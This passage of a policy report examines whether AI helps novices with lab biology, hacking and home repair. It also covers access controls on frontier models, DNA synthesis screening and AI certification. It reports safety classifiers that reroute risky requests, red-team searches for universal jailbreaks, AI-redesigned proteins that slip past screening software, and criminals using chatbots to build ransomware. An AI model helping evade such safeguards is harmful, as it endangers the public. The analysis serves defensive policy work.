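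Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves some caution, but it is probably the best estimate for novices using mid-2025 models. AI seems to have helped them a little, and it very likely didn't triple their chances of success.

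Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a similar pilot with 10 employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It also found no significant difference, but a trial that small could have detected only a very large one.

### Why written tests show more uplift

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models from about the same time. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks, all on a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

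The figure of 4.16 may exaggerate the gain a little. The largest improvement on any single test was about fourfold, so an average of 4.16 makes more sense as a ratio of odds than of scores. Someone who goes from 20% to 51% correct has improved their odds 4.16 times, but their score is only about two and a half times as high. That is still a much larger effect than anyone found in the laboratory.

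Part of the explanation is that someone in a laboratory has to act on an answer, while a written test only requires giving one. The test questions also came from experts, who knew what to ask and used the right technical terms. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to notice the problem, describe it to the AI model and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to show the problem.

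Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

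### Bad advice from the 2025 models

The AI models often gave bad advice, so participants' lack of manual skill doesn't fully explain the weak laboratory results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer, the kind of step where AI should have been most useful.

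The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choice. But many of them had ordered several pieces to be safe, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong ones in their final attempt (including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong). Another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. The true rate for an average novice is probably somewhat lower, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

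Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but this is still a prediction, because we can't infer from better answers to old questions how a new group of novices would use them.

Trials can't easily keep up with new models. Four leading models launched while the trial was running, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months, which would be cheaper than it sounds because testing an extra model costs little once the participants are there. This seems worth the money, because much of the debate still rests on models that almost nobody would choose today.

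### What the newest tests found

The AI companies' own trials are more recent, but they mostly involve people with scientific training. In a trial Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhDs wrote laboratory plans for producing a virus that is hard to make. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Average number of fatal errors |
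|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but even the best plan had two fatal errors. The groups were small, and the people with Opus 4.5 had an extra day, so the comparison between models is rough. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a trained biologist using it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues noticed that novices using AI models often scored lower than the models did alone.

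Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to develop a strategy. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. However, the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. There was no control group, which would have been stronger evidence than their opinion, but the exercise suggests that AI can make up for much of a scientist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least in developing a strategy.

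Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known biological or chemical weapon. It calls this a cautious judgement and says it is hard to be sure. OpenAI has treated GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry since August 2026. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI used that rating for models that could help "novices" create known threats, and defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Many of Active Site's participants would have met that definition, but a typical householder would not.

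These decisions have changed what the companies test. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's findings, points out that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 concentrated on experts because Anthropic already treated several models as able to help people with basic training. That focus is reasonable for deciding on safeguards, but it means we learn less about how far a complete beginner could get with AI help.

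Models tested without human users continue to improve. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Benchmarks are also moving closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces one with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in published papers don't prepare a model for failed experiments and ambiguous results.

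### Do beginners gain the most?

Some biosecurity researchers think trials should pay less attention to novices. Someone with training knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. The worst past cases also involved trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had graduate scientists, and American investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. On this view, by the time a trial shows that beginners can make a virus, people with more training will have been able to do so for some time.

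The main reply is that there are far more beginners. The expected number of successful attackers in any group is

Successful attackers = people in the group × share who would try × chance of success

Suppose one person in a million would try, whatever their training. This number and those below are made up to show how the argument works in a country the size of the United States.

| Group | People | Would try | Chance of success | Expected successes |
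|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant training | 300 million | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Science degree | 20 million | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Biology PhD | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 20 | 0.01 |

With these numbers, the people in the middle are the biggest danger, because the group is large enough to include some who would try and they know enough to have a chance of succeeding. But if AI made beginners ten times as likely to succeed and didn't help the others, the beginners' total would rise to 0.03, making beginners the biggest danger.

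The trials provide only limited evidence for choosing between these views. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the Active Site trial, AI helped people with slightly more biology experience about as much as the rest, but no participant had enough experience to make this a good test.

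Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas where the user knew least. One of them suspected this was an illusion, because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Later tests of Mythos 5.1 support that suspicion. The model gave overoptimistic plans until somebody challenged it, and users who didn't know how to challenge it tended to keep the errors. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but was less sure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise.

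People with some training therefore probably gain the most practical ability for now, even if beginners learn more new facts. This could change as models make fewer mistakes, because beginners' inability to catch them would matter less.

### Hacking by people with little skill

Hacking takes place entirely on a computer, so an AI model can do much of the work itself and a beginner has less to get wrong. Police and company reports describe several cases of beginners hacking with AI help.

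In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using other people's passwords to log in to Rakuten Mobile accounts and order phone lines to resell. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to help build the program involved, though the passwords came from elsewhere.

That August, Anthropic reported that someone apparently based in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and had offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person couldn't have written or fixed the hardest parts without AI.

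Amazon described a larger case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. AI let the attacker do the work of a team, but they still lacked an expert's skill and usually gave up when they met better-protected systems.

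These cases show that amateurs commit crimes with AI, which the biology trials can't show. They are less useful for measuring uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done with a search engine and the ready-made hacking tools that criminals have long shared. The companies also had to infer the attackers' skill from the traces of their attacks. But the ransomware case is fairly strong evidence of uplift if Anthropic was right that the seller depended on Claude for the hardest parts.

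All three cases involved older models. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model could qualify for that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Such a model could supply the expertise that Amazon's attacker lacked, so its developer has to control who can use it and for what. Biology raises the same concern. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that switches some questions to a weaker model.

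### Home repair

None of these trials tested home repair, though people do ask chatbots for practical help. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use classed roughly 8.5% of messages as requests for how-to advice, but that category includes much more than wiring and plumbing. The Bunnings case shows that a chatbot will sometimes explain how to do such a job, but not how well an amateur would then do it.

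In the laboratory, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a common procedure for which participants could get clear step-by-step instructions. Replacing a socket like for like is a similar job. AI did worst when the right choice depended on the particular materials the participant had. An amateur faces that problem when the wires behind an old socket don't match the usual colours, or when a solar kit might overload a circuit whose layout nobody knows.

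Home repair also gives people less feedback than the laboratory did. Participants in the Active Site trial could test their DNA, learn that it was wrong and try again as often as they liked, whereas a badly wired socket often seems fine. A chatbot could make the average socket safer and still increase the number of dangerous ones by encouraging more people to try. Suppose 100 people in a town add a socket using online videos, and 30 of the sockets are unsafe. If a chatbot cuts the unsafe share to 20% but raises the number of people who try to 200, 40 sockets will be unsafe.

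A trial could measure the first of those effects fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask novices to wire a socket on a practice wall with no power, giving half of them a chatbot and the other half only the internet. An electrician who doesn't know who had the chatbot would then open up every joint and judge whether the work is safe. If 40% of the internet group did safe work, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% with the chatbot. They would also have to survey householders to find out whether chatbots lead more people to attempt the work or put them off by warning them.

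## Limits on who may use powerful AI and who may buy synthetic DNA

Anyone may ask a chatbot how to wire a socket, but AI companies now restrict who can use their strongest models for hacking or virus research. The companies ask who the user is and what the work is for, much as a licensing body does. Sellers of synthetic DNA ask their customers similar questions. These sellers control a material that anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need, whichever AI model had helped them.

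### A model for about fifty organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and an attacker could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them.

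Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The programme was for organisations, so an amateur working alone had no obvious way to get access.

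Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need stronger safeguards than any developer, to its knowledge, had yet built.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

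Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An amateur can therefore use Fable 5 for almost anything else without proving who they are or what they know.

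Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, without finding one. The British government's AI testers made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks preventing such methods completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch attempts to develop them.

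The company set the classifiers to be cautious, and they reacted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even a rate that low produces a large number of false alarms. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is malicious, and that the classifiers catch 99% of malicious sessions but also react to 4% of harmless ones. These numbers are made up, apart from being consistent with the 5% limit. In a million sessions, the results would be

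Malicious sessions caught = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

Harmless sessions flagged = 999,990 × 0.04 ≈ 40,000

Only about one in 4,000 flagged sessions would be malicious, so giving the user a slightly worse answer is much more reasonable than refusing to answer or closing the account.

Anthropic had advertised Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery but rerouted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from researchers who learned about the rerouting. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first and that the company was working to improve them.

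Anthropic did narrow its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, the newer biology safeguards react 85% less often to harmless medical questions and elementary biology. Programmers using its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. Requests involving professional life sciences research still go to a weaker model unless the user has special access.

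### Three levels of access for security work

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program if the classifiers interrupt their work. Since October 2026 the program has had three levels, which work rather like the list of permitted jobs on a British gas engineer's card.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and "bug bounty hunters", who look for flaws in exchange for rewards. They need a paid account, government photo identification and a description of their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a target of two days for a decision.

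Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, individuals could apply to use its successors for defensive work. An amateur bug hunter could plausibly qualify. The checks establish who applicants are and what they say they do, but don't test their skill.

Red Team Access also lets users write exploits and carry out authorised attacks on computer systems. Only organisations can apply. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and show evidence of recent work. An organisation may give this access to up to 75 people.

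Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. The limit is 25 people. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and causing physical damage.

Applicants must also show that they can protect their accounts, because a thief can steal the password to an approved AI account, unlike an electrician's training. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into revealing a password.

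People who don't qualify can still hire someone who does. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to use the models on behalf of customers, provided the firm's own staff operate the model and check the results before handing them over. A small business could get its website tested this way, much as a householder hires an electrician instead of getting a licence.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which admits individuals. The technology blogger George Liu describes enrolling in it and then applying to Anthropic's programme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI keeps its least restricted security models for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

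Both companies are stricter about biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI. The company considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Institutions it accepts get more detailed answers about research that could be used for good or harm, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. An institution has to request the application from its account representative, which rules out most amateurs before any safety check.

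Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers do professional biology work with fewer restrictions. The company enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply, but says access is for vetted organisations.

| Access | Who can get it | Main checks | What it adds | Open to an individual amateur? |
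|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Selected organisations | Role in protecting critical software | Mythos Preview for defence | No |
| Claude Fable | Any customer | No special check | Strong general model, with limits on risky topics | Yes |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, work and account security | Defensive security work | Yes, if they do security work |
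| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of authorised testing and stronger account security | Writing exploits and authorised attacks | No |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Detailed review with the US government | Testing critical infrastructure | No |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetted life scientists | Professional work and affiliation | Advanced biology research | Probably not |
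| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Identity, with more vetting for stronger models | Fewer limits on security work | Yes, at the lower levels |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutional customers | Biosafety, security and purpose | More detailed biology answers | No |

The difference between the two fields is sensible. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after somebody reports it, so letting more people search for flaws helps defenders. Nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly. But the biology programmes exclude some harmless people only because they have no institution to support them.

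### Decisions without an outside appeal

These programmes resemble licensing, but the companies run them privately. Neither has a public register of approved users or an examination of its own. New Zealand's authorities used a disciplinary board to suspend the electrician whose mistake led to Trent Page's death. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to an independent body.

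Applicants can be refused for reasons other than a lack of skill or honesty. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company also considers an organisation's legal environment and whether somebody could force it to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. An excellent security firm could therefore be refused because of its country or its customers, neither of which it can easily change.

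Even approved users can have their work blocked. In a September 2026 email that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic's safeguards team advised a customer to report suspected mistakes through a form that the same team would review. It also said that some work, including developing ransomware, would stay blocked whatever the customer's status. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program* links to a post by a security researcher, Andre Boyle, who called the programme broken and urged others in the field to say so.

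The companies' decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. Anthropic sells its own tool for finding software flaws, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Outside firms need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos in their work for customers, and they can't yet sell a product that lets customers give the model their own instructions. There may be good safety reasons for these limits, but they also let Anthropic decide what its competitors may sell.

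A public register would help less here than it does for gas. Householders check the gas register before letting a stranger work on their boiler, but a list of people with access to hacking tools would mostly help thieves find accounts to steal. An independent appeal would be more valuable, and it wouldn't require the companies to reveal how their classifiers work. The companies should also publish how many people apply and how many they refuse, so that outsiders can tell whether Boyle's complaint is typical.

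Governments can override the companies' choices. In the summer of 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension interrupted ordinary customers' work as well as access to the hacking tools. After the government lifted the controls, the company restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that it was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide.

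### Why open-weight models limit these rules

Identity checks, classifiers and account suspensions can't restrain someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and that person can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, but an amateur can rent it or use a service that hosts the model.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. An average across many tests may not apply to hacking or biology, but it gives some idea of how long a restriction can keep an ability scarce.

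If a company restricts a model in April and open-weight models are three months behind, an equally capable model will be freely available in July. A nine-month gap would give defenders until the following January. Either gap could be long enough to fix many serious flaws, but only if the people who maintain the software can write and install repairs as fast as AI finds the flaws.

When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic restricts copying partly to slow this spread, because a competitor can train its own model on Fable's answers and may then release that model with weaker safeguards or none.

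One supplier's rules don't bind another supplier either. A gas fitter struck off the British register can't legally do gas work for anyone, but a person refused by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI, or the other way round, as Liu could have done. Someone refused by both can download a model. Access rules mostly stop people who need the best model or who give up after one refusal. That is still useful, since many criminals are opportunists, but the rules are weakest against a patient attacker.

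### How DNA sellers check an order

Controls on orders for synthetic DNA can apply regardless of which AI model the buyer used. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA instead of making it themselves. They send a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. A gene is often a thousand or more letters long.

A careful seller of synthetic DNA checks who the customer is, whether their organisation exists and whether the order makes sense for its work. It also compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A specialist reviews any match the software finds, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The seller may then ask the customer for an explanation, refuse the order or report it.

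The Active Site trial gave its novices their materials, so it didn't measure how many would have failed because a seller refused to supply them. For someone planning to make a dangerous virus, such a refusal could be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right sequence.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private organisations started working on ways to prevent misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software for sellers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The American government later used its research budget to encourage screening. Under its 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from sellers that followed the framework's rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In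 May 2025 a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

A new policy replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. Under the old framework, the government relied mainly on sellers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards for screening and verify the organisations that do it, and the health department will publish a list of sellers that meet the requirements. This system is similar to the product listing that Underwriters Laboratories developed.

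According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a seller that wants to be on the list must submit orders of 50 or more nucleotides for screening, verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA itself, without a seller to look at each order.

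### Where the DNA rules stop

The American policy applies to buyers with federal life-science funding, and not all of its purchasing rules have taken effect. An amateur who spends their own money can still buy from a seller that isn't on the list. Many of these buyers will be checked anyway, because sellers that want federally funded customers have a strong reason to join the list. But a malicious buyer can look for a seller that hasn't joined.

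The share of synthetic DNA orders that go to sellers who screen is a misleading measure of protection. If those sellers handled 90% of orders, an honest customer who chose without regard to screening would be checked nine times out of ten, but a customer trying to avoid the check would look for a seller that doesn't screen. Sellers also see only their own orders, so they may not recognise a pattern in what one customer buys from several companies.

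The advocacy group ARI (2026) supports a bill that would require every American seller to screen, and ten members of Congress, five from each party, urged the White House in a letter to make screening mandatory. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in a public call for legislation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that they also asked for compulsory record-keeping.

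FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes support from manufacturers, who have a commercial reason to want mandatory screening. Companies that already screen pay for software and specialists, while a competitor that doesn't screen can deliver faster and charge less. A common rule would remove that advantage. The AI companies also benefit if someone else can stop a dangerous project that their own safeguards missed, but their interest doesn't make the proposal less sensible.

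In Britain, government guidance from October 2024 recommends that sellers check both customers and sequences, but it creates no legal duty. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening as part of a larger law on biotechnology. ARI cited this as progress in January 2026, but the proposal won't bind sellers until the European Parliament and national governments agree to it. Sellers elsewhere may follow other rules or none.

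AI can also make sequence screening less reliable. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. They worked with the software's makers on a patch that caught most of the redesigned versions but missed a few per cent. Sellers will need to keep updating their software. Checks on customers also help, because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

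### A cancer vaccine for a dog

The same restrictions can affect people with good intentions. Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, has no training in biology. His dog, Rosie, had mast cell cancer, and chemotherapy had slowed the disease without shrinking her tumours. In March 2026, the newspaper The Australian reported that he had used AI to help create a personalised vaccine for her, and many retellings gave the AI most of the credit.

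Conyngham used ChatGPT to learn about treatments and plan what to do. It suggested immunotherapy, which helps the body's defences attack a cancer, and pointed him to a genetics centre at the University of New South Wales. He paid the centre about A$3,000 to read the DNA of Rosie's healthy cells and her tumour. With help from AI tools, he then compared the two to look for mutations that a vaccine might target. He also used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

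His years of data analysis make him an unusual amateur. Someone who had never handled a large data set would have had much more trouble with that comparison, even with the same chatbot.

Scientists did the physical work, none of which Conyngham could have done at home with a chatbot. Staff at the genetics centre did the sequencing. Páll Thordarson, who directs the university's RNA Institute, and his colleagues made the vaccine from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Rachel Allavena, a veterinary scientist at the University of Queensland, treated Rosie there, starting in December 2025.

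Conyngham also needed other people's permission. Research on animals in Australia requires approval from an ethics committee. He said he spent about three months of evenings preparing a document of roughly 100 pages, and that the paperwork was harder than designing the vaccine. Rosie's treatment went ahead under an approval Allavena already had for experimental immunotherapy in dogs. Each laboratory could also have turned him down, as a drug company did when he asked it for an experimental medicine.

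One large tumour shrank considerably after the injections, though another did not respond. Rosie had also received a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the vaccine. Results from a single dog can't show that the treatment works in general.

This arrangement resembles New Zealand's rule that an inspector must test an owner's new wiring before it goes live. Conyngham could explore any idea on his computer, while trained people controlled the steps that could hurt Rosie or anyone else. They also had reason to look closely at his plan, because their reputations and approvals were at stake.

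Stricter limits on access to AI might have stopped him earlier. He didn't belong to a research institution, so OpenAI's life-science programme would not have admitted him. Anthropic likewise restricts its discounted plan for laboratories to senior researchers at academic and non-profit institutions and the people they add. He didn't need special access, because ordinary models gave him enough help to approach the right scientists. If a future model's safeguards blocked that kind of help, it would be better to let a scientist who had agreed to supervise the project vouch for him than to require a university post.

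## Certification, professional-practice law and liability for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves who may use their strongest models, and customers mostly have to rely on the companies' own claims about how safe those models are. Certification would give customers an independent assessment, as UL's mark does for sockets.

### What a certificate could cover

A certificate for an AI system could cover the company, the product or the underlying model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and who is responsible for what. A company could meet this standard and still sell a chatbot that gives bad advice on wiring. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with UL 3115, which covers a particular product and its intended use. Certifying a general-purpose model is harder, because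 nobody can list everything people will ask it to do.

In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government unit, asked experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices how certification had worked for them. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a safety system to mature, because it needs agreed standards and test methods first. It also cited experience in cybersecurity suggesting that a product that keeps changing is hard to certify, and that a more detailed certificate may go out of date sooner. Both problems have since affected AI.

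### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to go through a conformity assessment, a check against rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and law enforcement.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay avoids the mistake Utah made when it brought its plug-in solar law into force before any kit could qualify, but it leaves high-risk systems without these checks for longer.

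For most Annex III uses, the company that makes the system also assesses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess only some biometric systems and products whose own safety laws require it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and colleagues argue that this dependence on older product laws produces a risk classification that doesn't adequately consider the risks specific to AI.

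Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot that its maker presents as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the maker consistently excluded high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks makers may find this hard because many advertise their models for recruitment or legal research. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

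Annex III does not list advice on home repairs. It does cover AI that helps keep electricity, gas and water supplies safe, but this means the supply networks, not the wiring and pipes inside a home. A company could therefore sell a chatbot for amateur electricians in Europe without a conformity assessment, provided it didn't also promote the chatbot for a listed use.

### When the model changes

A maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count if the maker predicted and documented them in advance.

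*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers software that ranks job applicants. The vendor replaces the software's general-purpose model with a newer one, and the rankings become noticeably more or less accurate. The vendor may need a new assessment, depending on what the first one anticipated. Vendors therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly, so that it covers later updates.

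Updates can also affect other products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they get worse afterwards. The second system bases its alarm thresholds on the first one's scores. If an update changes how the first scores patients, the second may miss warning signs even though nobody has altered it. A GFCI can lose its protection in a similar way when someone plugs a solar kit into its circuit. In both cases, the original certificate doesn't show whether the combination is safe.

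General-purpose chatbots usually have no original assessment at all, so there is nothing to compare an update with.

### How UL certifies an AI product

UL Solutions certifies products that contain AI. It assesses them against UL 3115, an "outline of investigation" published on 31 October 2025. Its first rules for plug-in solar were also an outline of investigation. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March, for an energy management system from Qcells and a product called Omniconn Platform 4.0.

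The maker sends UL Solutions documents showing how it built the system, and UL's staff assess them against the outline. They consider how the maker handles data, how people can oversee the system, and how the maker will monitor and update it. In *Building Trust in AI* (2026), published by UL Solutions, chief scientist Robert Slone says the company currently provides the service "entirely through document review". He also says that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a review of documents alone.

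The certificate applies to one version of the product, for one use, at one point in time. UL Solutions expects continuing monitoring and recertification as the product changes. The limit is sensible, but it may leave a buyer unsure whether the certificate still applies after an update.

UL's early engineers tested safes by heating and dropping them. Reading a maker's account of its own AI is a much weaker check, because the maker may never have tried the situation in which the system fails. Still, UL had a reason to rely more on documents in its 2020 standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. UL (2021) told the American standards agency NIST that it had decided its usual detailed requirements were impractical for that standard. The standard instead asks for a safety case, in which the maker claims that the product is acceptably safe in stated conditions and supports the claim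 with arguments and evidence. The maker also has an independent expert look for gaps. This can work well if the evidence includes demanding tests, but without them the expert may approve a well-written case for an unsafe product.

### Independent auditors in American states

American states have concentrated on the companies that make the most powerful models. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state AI law to require independent audits. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), large developers must publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and hire auditors to assess whether they comply with the law. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts later. The auditors must be experienced, and developers must give them all the material they need (DLA Piper). They mainly check the developer's compliance, which is not the same as certifying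 that its model gives safe advice.

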